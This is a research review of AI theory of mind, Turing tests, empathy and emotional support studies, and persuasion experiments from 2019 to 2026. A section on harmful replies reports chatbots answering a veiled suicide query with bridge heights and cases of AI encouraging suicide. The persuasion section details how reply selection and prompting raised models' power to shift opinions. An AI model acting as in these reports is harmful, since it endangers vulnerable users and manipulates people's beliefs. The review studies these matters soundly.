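Kosinski argues for crediting language models with theory of mind, partly because training on text might produce the ability even though nobody was aiming for it. A model predicting how a story continues after the sentence "Virginie believes that Floriane thinks that Akasha is happy" would do better if it kept the three women's states of mind apart. Kosinski also cites researchers who decoded characters' beliefs from the numbers inside a language model, which would be unexpected if the model were only repeating labels. Finally,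 he argues that psychologists already treat theory-of-mind tests as good evidence about children, so anyone who rejects the same evidence about a machine should explain the difference.

In the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. His replies are perfect, but he understands none of them. One standard reply is that the man is only part of the system, and the whole system may understand Chinese even if he doesn't, just as a Chinese speaker understands the language though no single neuron does. Kosinski drew on this debate to suggest that a model might have an ability that none of its components has.

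Ullman's objection does not depend on Searle's. He believes that a machine could in principle have theory of mind, and that building in explicit models of how people reason would be a good way to achieve it. But he points out that people judge a mind partly by how its behaviour comes about. For example, it would be rude to ignore a person who wishes us a nice day, but we can ignore a recording of the same words triggered by a detector. Children also pass these tests after hearing far less language than a model reads, so they have had fewer chances to pick up the answers.

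*Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to animal research, where experimenters have learned to rule out simpler explanations one at a time. Kosinski's controls exclude some simple rules, but Pang and colleagues wanted further tests to exclude associative learning, in which a system links things that have often occurred together without representing anyone's beliefs.

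A model's inner workings matter to a prediction about skill mainly because they affect how the model will do in unfamiliar cases. The rule of repeating the label can no longer explain what the best models do, since they have passed too many stories in which it gives the wrong answer. More elaborate associations might explain it, but the more new cases those associations cover, the less it matters to a forecaster whether they count as understanding. Stories like Mary's are now the best support for Ullman's scepticism, since few people would need a reminder that she can't see through the can.

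These tests also make the task easier by putting the relevant facts into words. Social perceptiveness depends partly on noticing people's reactions, and a waiter whose customers are getting angry has no written summary of who knows what. Good scores on written stories are strong evidence that machines can reason about minds, but much weaker evidence that they would notice the reactions a good waiter notices.

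### Five minutes with a stranger

The Loebner Prize failures that Frey and Osborne cited in 2013 no longer show what programs can do. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. Players identified their partner correctly in 68% of games overall, but in only 60% of games with a language model.

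Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a more demanding test at the University of California San Diego. A judge exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. If the machine's imitation were perfect, judges would choose it half the time. Jones and Bergen first reported the results in 2025, in *Large language models pass the Turing test*. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games, significantly more often than they picked the actual person. They took Meta's LLaMA-3.1 for the human in 56%, which is too close to half to distinguish from chance.

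Both models were told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without the persona, and told only to seem human, GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and LLaMA-3.1 to 38%. GPT-4o, also without a persona, scored 21%, slightly below the 23% for Weizenbaum's ELIZA. ELIZA perhaps scored higher because few judges expected a modern AI to be so bad at conversation.

The persona makes the result a little less impressive, since people supplied the idea of what would seem human. But unlike ELIZA, GPT-4.5 had no hand-written replies. It had only a description of a character, which it had to play on whatever subject a judge raised. Jones and Bergen (2026) reported in the journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, that three AI systems had now reached at least 50%.

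In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) reported 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 37 AI agents. The tasks included conversation, captioning pictures and associating words. The gap between people and machines had narrowed but not closed across the whole set of tasks.

Whether GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test depends on whose definition of the test one uses. Turing's criterion was whether an interrogator would guess wrong as often with a machine in the game as with a man pretending to be a woman, with no fixed percentage or time limit. His 70% forecast is often cited as the criterion, but *Who are you?* points out that it was a separate prediction.

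| | Turing's forecast | Jones and Bergen | The 2002 wager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Five minutes | Five minutes, with both candidates at once | Two hours with each candidate |
| Judges | Average interrogators | Volunteers, none chosen by the two sides in a bet | Three, whom a committee selects |
| What the machine must achieve | Judges identify it correctly no more than 70% of the time | Judges choose it over a person at least half the time | Two of three judges call it human, and it ranks level with or above most of the people |

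Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games and identified it correctly in only 27%, so it beat Turing's forecast by a wide margin. It also did better than any man could be expected to do at passing for a woman, and that comparison is as close to Turing's criterion as a test can get without the original parlour game.

This is better evidence that a model can seem human than that it understands other people. The best argument that the two are connected is that a good impostor has to anticipate what will make the judge suspicious, which requires guessing what the judge believes. Jones called the test "a game about lying for the models" in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*. But five minutes of small talk seldom requires anyone to infer that another person holds a false belief, and a model could do well by imitating how young people write online. Judges also have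 only a few minutes to find a weakness, and ELIZA's 23% suggests that many miss even obvious ones. Jones and Bergen wrote that their results raise questions about how well the test measures intelligence.

Kapor and Kurzweil's 2002 bet gives judges much more time, and its page showed no result in April 2026. The Metaculus question about the bet remains open until the end of 2029, and forecasters still favour Kurzweil. On a separate question, their median date for a machine to pass a long test with informed, adversarial judges is May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033. Even if a machine could pass, Kurzweil would win only if someone organised the test.

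## Empathy and emotional support, 2022 to 2026

People use the word "empathy" for at least three things. When a man says he is fine about his divorce but doesn't sound it, a friend may recognise that he is lonely, find a reply that makes him feel understood, or feel some of his sadness herself. A good friend often does all three, but a swindler can recognise loneliness without sharing it, and someone who shares it deeply may still say something clumsy.

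Psychologists call recognising another person's feeling "cognitive empathy" and sharing it "emotional empathy". They often add "motivational empathy", which means caring about that person and wanting to help. Most experiments with machines have assessed the written reply, because readers can judge it without knowing what, if anything, the writer felt.

Whether a machine counts as empathetic can depend entirely on how empathy is defined. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, a plan for a review of the research, notes that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. A machine could meet that standard without feeling anything, so people who object that it cannot feel are applying a stricter one. The stricter standard may be justified in some settings. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) distinguishes a care assistant,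 which mainly has to be useful, from applications such as therapy, where many people think a patient must feel truly cared for.

### Arguments that a machine cannot have empathy

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather argued that empathic AI is "impossible, immoral, or both" (*In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, 2021). They granted that machines might become quite good at cognitive empathy, but denied that machines could have emotional empathy, which they thought depends on biological emotions that resonate with another person's. They also denied that machines could have a motive to help. Without that motive, they argued, a machine's reply could do a patient good only by accident.

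Montemayor and colleagues listed three benefits of a doctor's empathy. Patients drop hints about what worries them and say more if the doctor seems moved. They are more likely to follow treatment if they trust the doctor, and they trust a doctor who seems genuinely worried about them. They also cope better with bad news when the doctor is empathetic. Montemayor and colleagues held that patients get all three benefits by experiencing the doctor's empathy as it happens, and that a machine has no empathy for them to experience.

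This argument has a gap. Montemayor and colleagues themselves say that patients benefit when they feel that somebody cares, and a patient could feel that way about a machine, rightly or wrongly. They answered that deceiving patients in this way is wrong. If patients know they are talking to a machine, it becomes something like a "smart journal" that helps them reflect. The researchers did not expect a journal to bring the same clinical benefits, but added that somebody should test this.

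The prediction that a machine cannot produce the benefits of a doctor's empathy is a claim about skill, unlike the in-principle claim that a machine cannot share a feeling. The skill claim has held so far, though mainly for lack of tests. Researchers have mostly measured how empathetic a reply sounds and seldom whether patients then disclosed more or took their medicine.

The psychologist Anat Perry gave two other reasons in a 2023 article, *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*. She accepted that AI can learn to say the right words, but thought that knowing they came from AI "demolishes any potential for sensing that one's pain or joy is genuinely being shared". She also argued that people value empathy because it takes time and emotional effort. A friend who stays up late to listen shows that you matter to her, while a chatbot would do the same for anyone without effort. Tagesson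 and Stenseke (2024) quoted both reasons in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* to dispute them.

| | Recognising a feeling | Replying so that someone feels understood | Sharing the feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montemayor and colleagues | Possible | Possible, but deceptive or without the same clinical benefits | Impossible |
| Perry | Possible | Possible until the person learns the source | Impossible |

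Tagesson and Stenseke replied that attitudes to machines can change. Some people distrust psychologists and avoid therapy that would help them, but nobody concludes from this that therapy is worthless. They also cited an experiment in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathetic, and doubted that the people receiving that empathy would have valued it less. This second reply is weaker, because someone who believes her empathy is unlimited still has limited time and chooses to spend some of it listening.

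In *In praise of empathic AI*, Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024) set aside whether AI really feels empathy and asked when its "expressions of empathy" help people and when they do harm. But some writers still hold that AI cannot empathize, even in principle. *Why care resists coding*, an article on the moral limits of medical AI, drew on Montemayor and colleagues to argue that a simulation can reproduce the outward signs of empathy without its moral basis.

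### Doctors, crisis volunteers and chatbots

The first widely known comparison used questions from AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified doctors answer strangers for free. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, gave ChatGPT 195 questions that doctors had already answered. Health professionals then compared the answers without knowing who had written them. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review of such research, reports that the raters scored 45.1% of the chatbot's answers as empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors', and preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of evaluations.

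That version of ChatGPT is long out of date, and doctors typing free advice to strangers are not a demanding comparison. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, used a more demanding one. They wrote ten short accounts of personal experiences, half happy and half sad, and collected replies from GPT-4 and two groups of people. The first group was the best five of ten online participants, as ranked by research staff, and the second was five trained volunteers from a Toronto crisis line.

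Readers rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than either group's. In the comparison with the crisis volunteers, the AI averaged 4.08 out of 5 and the volunteers averaged 3.47. Readers who did not know the source chose the AI's reply 74% of the time, and those who did know chose it 62%. The AI's lead was larger for sad experiences than for happy ones.

The crisis volunteers had trained to talk on the telephone, where they can hear a caller crying and ask a question, but in the experiment they wrote a single paragraph to an imaginary person. In a further comparison, readers rated the volunteers' replies no higher than those of the selected online participants, which suggests that the volunteers did not use what they had learned in training. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about short written replies but weak evidence about crisis lines.

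### The average and the exceptions

Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 studies that used real patients' questions or conversations. AI came out significantly ahead in 13 of them. To combine results from different rating scales, the researchers used the standardised mean difference:

d = (average AI rating − average human rating) / standard deviation of the ratings

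The standard deviation measures how widely ratings spread around their average. Thirteen studies had usable figures, and together they gave a d of 0.87 in favour of AI. If both sets of ratings follow bell curves with the same spread, the chance that a random AI reply scores higher than a random human one is

P = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A d of 0 gives 50%, and 0.87 gives 73%. Howcroft and colleagues estimated that the difference is worth about two points on a ten-point scale.

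The studies disagreed so much that the average may not describe any particular clinic.

| Who wrote the human replies | AI model | d in favour of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patient relations officers, answering complaints | GPT-4 | 2.08 |
| Doctors on AskDocs | GPT-3.5 | 1.91 |
| Licensed mental health professionals | GPT-4 | 0.97 |
| Doctors, nurses and other staff, writing to their own patients | GPT-4 | 0.48 |
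| Neurologists | GPT-3.5 | 0.15 |
| Dermatologists, writing to their own patients | GPT-3.5 | −0.99 |

Only two of the 15 studies had staff write to their own patients with the medical records available. In one, the AI's lead was below average. In the other, an older model lost to dermatologists. Clinicians' knowledge of their patients may outweigh the AI's eloquence, but two studies are far too few to establish this.

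The neurologists' study was the only one that measured empathy with an established questionnaire, and it produced the smallest lead for AI. Most of the others used a single rating of how empathetic a reply was, and readers giving that rating may mostly reward a sympathetic opening sentence.

Howcroft and colleagues contrasted their findings with the 2019 Topol Review, which the British government commissioned to plan for new technology in the health service. The review called empathy and compassion an essential human skill "that AI cannot replicate". In *Empathy in the Age of AI*, the physician John Lantos recalled that thoughtful doctors had similarly assumed machines would take over the paperwork and leave doctors free to be more humane. As a claim about skill, the Topol Review's statement has failed for written replies, but it still holds for in-person care, which is most of a nurse's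 work with patients.

A plausible explanation for the machines' success is that they were trained on so many attempts at consolation. Desmond Ong, a psychologist quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, said AI "has learned all the right things to say". Another psychologist, Mark Thornton, attributed its apparent empathy to the collective intelligence of the people whose writing it learned from. When Kurzweil made his bet in 2002, he expected machines to learn from human interaction on the web, and he was right that this writing contains enough for them to learn to write short replies.

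### Testing the objections

The doctors may have done badly because they were in a hurry. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) examined this in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, using 65 of the original AskDocs questions. Student coders who did not know who had written the answers scored their features from 1 (absent) to 3 (very present). On average, they gave the doctors' answers 2.42 for seeming rushed and the chatbot's 1.11. The chatbot's answers also contained more reassurance, acknowledgement of the patient's feelings and signs of attention to what the patient had written.

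The University of Leicester's *AI is beating doctors at empathy* argues from such findings that AI is ahead because health systems have prevented doctors from behaving like human beings. That may well be true of doctors, but it explains much less about Ovsyannikova's participants, who wrote their replies for an experiment rather than between appointments. In any case, the relevant comparison for a patient is with the doctor who actually replies, even if that doctor is tired.

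Chatbots' lead in empathy is partly due to their longer answers. In one study from Howcroft's review, ChatGPT's full answers seemed more empathetic than those of plastic surgeons and their colleagues, but its brief answers were not significantly better. Longer answers can also be better, because showing understanding takes words. But a clinic that asks its chatbot to be brief may not get the full advantage.

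These experiments did not test tone of voice, well-judged silence or touch. Raters judged only text in all the studies in Howcroft's review, including one in which patients spoke to the machine and heard its replies aloud but raters read a transcript. Voice systems existed by then, and the reviewers suggested testing them in telephone consultations, which make up about a quarter of British general practice appointments.

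The raters also had not asked the questions themselves, even when they were patients. *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, a German study from 2024, compared ChatGPT's answers to 100 questions from an online platform with those of the specialists there. Sixty-four patients gave ChatGPT an average of 4.18 out of 5 for empathy and the specialists 2.70.

Two sets of experiments had recipients rate the replies themselves. Yin, Jia and Wakslak had participants describe a difficult situation of their own and rate a reply to it. AI's replies made them feel more heard than human ones did. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, also found that people rated AI's replies about their own lives higher, but only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Both results favor AI, as the outside ratings did, but some of the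 large differences in the outside ratings may not carry over to recipients.

Blinding also sometimes fails. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of advice about medicines, evaluators identified the chatbot's answers as machine-written in 209 of 210 cases, and the physicians did better. If raters mark down answers they recognise as machine-written, failed blinding would make AI look worse than it is, so it can't easily explain the results that favour AI.

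Newer models have continued to outperform doctors who reply on Reddit. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* tested GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on ten qualities, including empathy. Doctors' replies received significantly more negative ratings than the models' on every quality except the use of references. Assessors disputed GPT-5's empathy more often than Gemini's.

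### Emotional intelligence tests

Emotional intelligence tests assess emotion recognition and good judgement with questions that can be marked. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five tests that psychologists use on people. The models averaged 81% correct, against 56% for people in earlier studies of the same tests.

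In one example from the test, a colleague has stolen Michael's idea and is being congratulated for it. Test-takers choose whether Michael should argue with the colleague, talk to his superior, silently resent it, or steal an idea in return. Talking to his superior is scored as correct.

This is good evidence that models know what experts consider sensible. But the model is told what happened, whereas a real person in Michael's position might only mention that he is sleeping badly. The model also chooses from a list of responses, so it never has to think of one. And the question ends before the conversation with the superior, which could still go badly if Michael chose the wrong words. The best response may also depend on details that aren't given, such as whether the superior is the colleague's best friend.

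A model may also answer a question correctly but fail to apply the answer, as GPT-4o did in the example of Mary's mouldy chips. The same could happen in emotional support, and a multiple-choice test would not detect it.

Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT write new versions of the tests, which were about as difficult as the originals when several hundred people took them. A model that had only memorised published answers probably couldn't do this, because writing a test question requires inventing a situation and deciding which response is best.

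### Whether people feel better

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) reports the first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI. The chatbot, Therabot, was developed at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. The researchers recruited 210 people who had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list.

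Among participants with depression who used Therabot, symptoms fell by an average of 51%. Anxiety symptoms fell by 31% in those with an anxiety disorder, and concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% in those at risk of an eating disorder. After eight weeks, depression scores had fallen by 7.9 points in the Therabot group and 4.2 points in the waiting-list group, on a questionnaire with a maximum score of 27. About half of the improvement in depression would therefore probably have happened without the chatbot, but the remaining difference is still large for such trials.

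A waiting list is an easy comparison for Therabot to beat, because people on it know they are getting nothing, while the others have something new to try and a reason to hope. Research staff also monitored Therabot's conversations, which may not happen with an ordinary app. The trial shows that a supervised chatbot can do better than waiting, which counts against Weizenbaum's belief that a helper without empathy could not help at all. It cannot show whether Therabot does as well as a therapist, because no participants were assigned to one. As a claim about skill, the prediction that machines will not match therapists still holds.

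In *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy*, Rubin, Arnon, Perry and colleagues (2024) distinguished patients who mainly want practical techniques from those who mainly want somebody to care, and expected chatbots to serve the first group much better. Many patients want both, or are mistaken about which they need. Earlier research on internet programmes partly fits this view. In one programme, patients' relationship with the programme itself predicted whether their symptoms improved, while their relationship with the human therapist predicted whether they stayed in treatment.

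Other researchers have studied briefer kinds of help, such as reappraisal, which means finding a less painful way to see an event. If a friend promised to buy you a birthday dinner and forgot, you might tell yourself that she had a busy week and that the offer shows she cares. Amit Goldenberg of Harvard Business School had people and ChatGPT write reappraisals for short descriptions of upsetting situations (reported in Sidik, 2026, *AI Helps Human Caregivers Reframe Patient Experiences*). Human judges rated ChatGPT's as more effective, empathetic and novel than 80% of the human ones.

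Those judges rated suggestions, and a suggestion that looks helpful may not change how anybody feels. In *AI is becoming the shoulder we cry on, and that worries me*, Vivek (2026) reports more direct evidence from a 2026 study, which found that leading chatbots can outperform people at easing anger and fear. Calming someone is a real benefit, though a smaller one than treating a disorder, and it is occasionally the wrong aim. A woman whose partner frightens her, for example, may need to act on her fear.

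### Harmful replies

Chatbot replies can look excellent on average even when a few are terrible. Moore, Grabb and colleagues looked for the terrible replies in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025). In one test, a user says that he has just lost his job and asks which bridges in New York are taller than 25 metres. A therapist would recognise a possible suicide plan, but one commercial therapy chatbot answered with the height of the Brooklyn Bridge's towers.

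The failure resembles those in the theory-of-mind tests. The chatbot had both facts, and a model asked directly whether the man might be at risk could well have said yes, but the chatbot was asked about bridges and answered that question.

Moore and colleagues also described people with various conditions to the models and asked, for example, whether they would work closely with each person. The models showed more stigma towards people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence than towards people with depression. Patients with schizophrenia may therefore get worse support than the ratings suggest, since few of the ratings came from people with schizophrenia.

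Sidik notes documented cases in which AI encouraged a user to commit suicide. We can't tell from these cases how often this happens, or whether the same people would have found better help elsewhere. But they do show that an experiment with a few hundred mildly unhappy volunteers is poorly suited to finding the worst outcomes. Rubin and colleagues worried about slower harm on crisis lines, where some people call repeatedly because they want human contact. Such callers might get worse with only a machine to talk to, and other users might come to depend on it too much.

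### What the label changes

Ruben and colleagues separated the effects of a reply's actual author and its stated author. They gave each of 1,454 participants one reply from AskDocs or ChatGPT and said, sometimes falsely, that a doctor or a chatbot had written it. The participants imagined themselves as the patient and rated the reply's empathy from 1 to 5.

| Actual author | Label: doctor | Label: chatbot |
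|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Doctor | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Replacing a doctor's words with a chatbot's raised the rating by about 1.0 point, while changing the label from doctor to chatbot lowered it by about 0.3. Correctly labelled chatbot responses therefore still scored higher than correctly labelled doctors' responses. Chatbot responses labelled as a doctor's scored highest.

Other experiments have found the same penalty. BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025) describes nine studies by Perry, her student Matan Rubin and others, with more than 6,000 participants. People found the same AI-written reply more supportive and caring when they believed that a human had written it. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice as less empathetic when it was credited to AI than when it was credited to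 a doctor, and the drop was as large when it was credited to a doctor working with AI. A doctor who openly uses AI to make her messages more empathetic may therefore lose some of that benefit.

The label's effect depends on how large AI's lead was to begin with. Accurate labels eliminated the lead in the experiments by Yin and colleagues and roughly halved it in those by Ovsyannikova and colleagues.

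Perry was right that people value a reply less when they know it came from AI. Her claim that this knowledge "demolishes" any sense of shared feeling looks too strong, although most of these studies asked about empathy in general rather than shared feeling. Wenger and colleagues came closer to testing her claim by asking whether people felt connected to the responder and whether the reply felt authentic. On those questions, replies openly labelled as AI had no reliable lead over high-quality human replies, but their ratings did not collapse as Perry's claim would suggest. The human replies came from strangers, and people might rate a reply from a sister differently.

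Beliefs about an AI can also make it seem more empathetic. Tagesson and Stenseke cite an experiment in which researchers led some participants to believe that an AI had caring motives. Those participants found it more empathetic than participants who believed it was manipulative or had no motive. If beliefs have this effect, the size of the label effect depends partly on what people currently think of AI, and forecasters shouldn't treat it as fixed.

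### What people choose

Wenger and colleagues tested which source people would pick for themselves, which these ratings do not show. In their first three studies, participants imagined a situation, such as arriving to visit a father and learning that he had died in his sleep, then picked a reply from one of two decks, truthfully labeled "HUMAN" and "AI". In the fourth study, participants described six experiences of their own, chose a source for each, and later received real replies to up to two of them.

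| Study | Participants | Choices of a human reply | Participants who mostly chose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined situations, replies by students | 152 | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| The same, with a student sample | 196 | 57.8% | 16.3% |
| Imagined situations, high-quality human replies | 195 | 62.1% | 11.3% |
| Participants' own experiences | 148 | 58.4% | 25.7% |

People chose humans more often in every study, yet they rated the AI replies as more empathetic and felt more heard by them. Wenger and colleagues called this the "AI empathy choice paradox". It is less of a paradox if people also value knowing that a person wrote to them, even when the reply is clumsy.

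Perry's argument about effort implies that people would see human replies as more effortful, but they saw the AI replies that way. Perhaps they judged effort by length and polish, or answered as though the AI were a person. In two of the studies, however, perceived effort raised the ratings of human replies more than those of AI replies, which gives her argument some support. The gap in ratings therefore narrowed when a person had clearly made an effort.

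The ratings are not a randomised comparison of humans and machines, because people rated only replies from the source they had picked, although the researchers adjusted for some other differences. The choices may also understate the preference for people, since someone offered two decks twenty times may try both out of curiosity, which would pull the results towards 50%.

The preference claim is holding in the sense that most people would rather have sympathy from a person than from a machine when both are equally available. But participants knowingly chose the machine about four times in ten, so the stronger claim that people will refuse a machine's sympathy, which Kai-Fu Lee may have assumed, has failed.

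Behaviour outside the laboratory is consistent with these findings. Sidik cites a 2024 study by Stanford researchers in which 24% of American AI users had turned to AI with mental health problems. Wysa, a digital therapist, has had more than 117,000 patients across 31 British talking-therapy services, according to a company figure reported by Howcroft and colleagues. When OpenAI made ChatGPT less friendly, users complained that it sounded like a robot and the company reversed the change, according to Nautilus' *Your Chatbot Friend Is Only Pretending to Like You*. Many of these people presumably know they are talking to a machine, as did the users who confided in ELIZA.

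Heavy use of AI for emotional support doesn't prove that people prefer it. Goldenberg thinks people turn to AI because it is cheap, available and willing to listen at any time. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Daryl Cameron said that people who use AI often were no more willing than others to choose it for empathy, and Joshua Wenger suggested that it may be most valuable when no human is available. Their experiments offered a person and a machine on equal terms, but someone awake with worry at three in the morning is choosing between a chatbot now and a more expensive therapist in six weeks.

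## Persuasion, from the 2019 debating machine to the expert contests of 2026

Most experiments on machine empathy rely on what people say about a reply, which may not show whether it helped them. Persuasion is easier to test because researchers can compare people's stated opinions before and after a conversation.

### Measuring a change of mind

Researchers usually measure agreement from 0 to 100 and compare people who met a persuader with a control group that had a neutral chat. The persuasive effect is

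effect = (change in the persuaded group) − (change in the control group)

If average agreement rises from 48 to 60 among people who talked with a persuader, and from 48 to 50 among people who chatted about cats, the effect is 12 − 2 = 10 percentage points.

An effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest didn't move, so it doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides.

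Researchers compare a machine with people by subtracting the human persuaders' effect from the machine's. Many experiments have no human persuaders, so they can show that a machine changes minds, but not that it does so better than a person would.

### The debating machine and Altman's forecast

IBM's Project Debater searched hundreds of millions of newspaper articles for claims and evidence and arranged what it found into speeches. In February 2019 it debated Harish Natarajan, a former finalist at the world debating championships, before an audience in San Francisco. The machine argued for the motion that governments should subsidise preschools. Audience support for the motion fell from 79% to 62% during the debate, so Natarajan won. Yet 58% of the audience said the machine had done more to improve their knowledge of the subject, while 20% said Natarajan had.

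One debate without a control group proves little, and the machine started at a disadvantage because 79% of the audience already agreed with it, leaving few people to win over and many who could change their minds. But in *An autonomous debating system* (2021), IBM's Noam Slonim and colleagues wrote that in debating "humans still prevail" and that substantial progress would require new methods. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise say that early systems could not match professional debaters' rhetoric.

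Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a prediction in the other direction on 25 October 2023. He wrote that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" (post reproduced in Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). The forecast gives an order of events but no year, and it doesn't define "superhuman", though the word most naturally means better than the best people, not just better than average.

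### Conspiracy beliefs

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed conspiracy theories discussed a theory of their choice with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect remained two months later. Many psychologists had thought that no brief conversation could durably change such beliefs.

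In 2026 *Science*, which had published the paper, issued an expression of concern about it. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, explains that the researchers applied the screening criteria inconsistently in the paper and the analysis, and that a coding error added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers sent *Science* corrected results, which they said matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and size. The journal was still evaluating them when it published the notice. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the finding in two independent experiments.

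The original team has also repeated the test with new participants. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) report that average belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6 out of 100 after a conversation with GPT-4. With GPT-5.2 it fell from 80.5 to 65.9, while belief among people who discussed an unrelated topic fell by 1.4 points. The relative drops were about 14% and 18%, somewhat smaller than the original 20%. In the GPT-5.2 experiment, 23% of those who had leaned towards believing their theory ended up leaning against it.

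People did not attempt the same task in any of these experiments. The researchers suspect that people might do about as well if they could supply comparable evidence, but hardly anyone can, since even someone who has read everything about the moon landings may meet a believer who wants to discuss the Kennedy assassination.

### Level with people, on average

Francesco Salvi and colleagues had participants debate online against either another person or GPT-4, and gave some of the opponents personal details about the participants. Reason's *AI Chatbots Might Already Be Better Than Humans at Debating* lists these as age, sex, ethnicity, employment and political affiliation. The preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), reported that participants had 81.7% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent after debating GPT-4 with these details than after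 debating a person without them. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, by Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), gives the figure in the published 2025 version as 81.2%.

A rise in odds can sound more impressive than it is. If two persuaders are equally good, the odds that the first does better are 1 to 1. Raising those odds by 81.2% makes them 1.812 to 1, which is a probability of 1.812 / 2.812, or 64.4%. Ignoring ties, then, GPT-4 was the more persuasive about 64 times in 100.

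Without the personal details, GPT-4's advantage in the preprint shrank to 21.3%, which chance could explain. Human opponents did not detectably benefit from having the details. Salvi's team concluded that the machine was much better at tailoring its arguments to the listener. That may be so, but with only 150 debates in each condition, the true figure behind the 81.7% estimate could plausibly have been anywhere from 26% to 161%.

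Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined this study with six others, for a total of 17,422 participants. The average gap in persuasiveness between machines and people was 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing.

That average covers very different contests. Seven of the 12 comparisons involved a single written message instead of a conversation, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old when the literature search ended in May 2025. Chance would explain only about a quarter of the variation between results. The choice of model, the format and the subject together seemed to account for most of the rest, but a statistical model with several factors will fit 12 results well almost regardless of whether those factors matter. "Rough parity" is a fair summary of the research up to early 2025,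 but it is a poor guide to how persuasive the best model of the time could be in conversation.

Dalmiere and colleagues had 835 people read texts on ten political issues. GPT-4's texts, personalised for each reader, changed opinions no more than neutral texts did.

*This House Debates AI* (2026) returned to formal debate, testing a language model against human experts in Oxford-style debates. Five raters judged each anonymised debate. The model won 51.2% of its debates and ranked sixth among 21 debaters. Raters generally scored it higher for qualities such as clarity and confidence, but not for how convincing its arguments were. This is a large advance on Project Debater, but still some way from superhuman.

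### What makes a model persuasive

By 2025 there was enough evidence that machines could persuade people, but little evidence of why some were more persuasive than others. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers varied the models' size, training and instructions, and the information each model had about the participant.

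| What the researchers changed | Average gain in persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in pre-training | 1.6 points |
| Picking the most promising of at least 12 possible replies, in open models | 2.3 points |
| The same, in commercial models | 0.6 points |
| A prompt to supply facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 points |

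The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far each possible reply would shift the listener's opinion, and the persuader sent the reply with the largest predicted shift. This raised the effect of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as a version of GPT-4o that was far larger and more expensive. Training models to copy 9,000 of the most successful earlier conversations made no significant difference.

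Bigger models were reliably more persuasive when the researchers had trained them for conversation in the same way, but among models that companies had trained by their own methods, the relationship between size and persuasiveness was too weak to detect. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o was about 3.5 points more persuasive than an August 2024 version, a larger difference than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The two versions were believed to be the same size, so the difference presumably came from post-training.

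The small gain from personal information seems to contradict Salvi. The results may differ partly because the 2025 experiments were far larger and so less affected by chance. Personal information also adds less when someone is already typing out her opinions.

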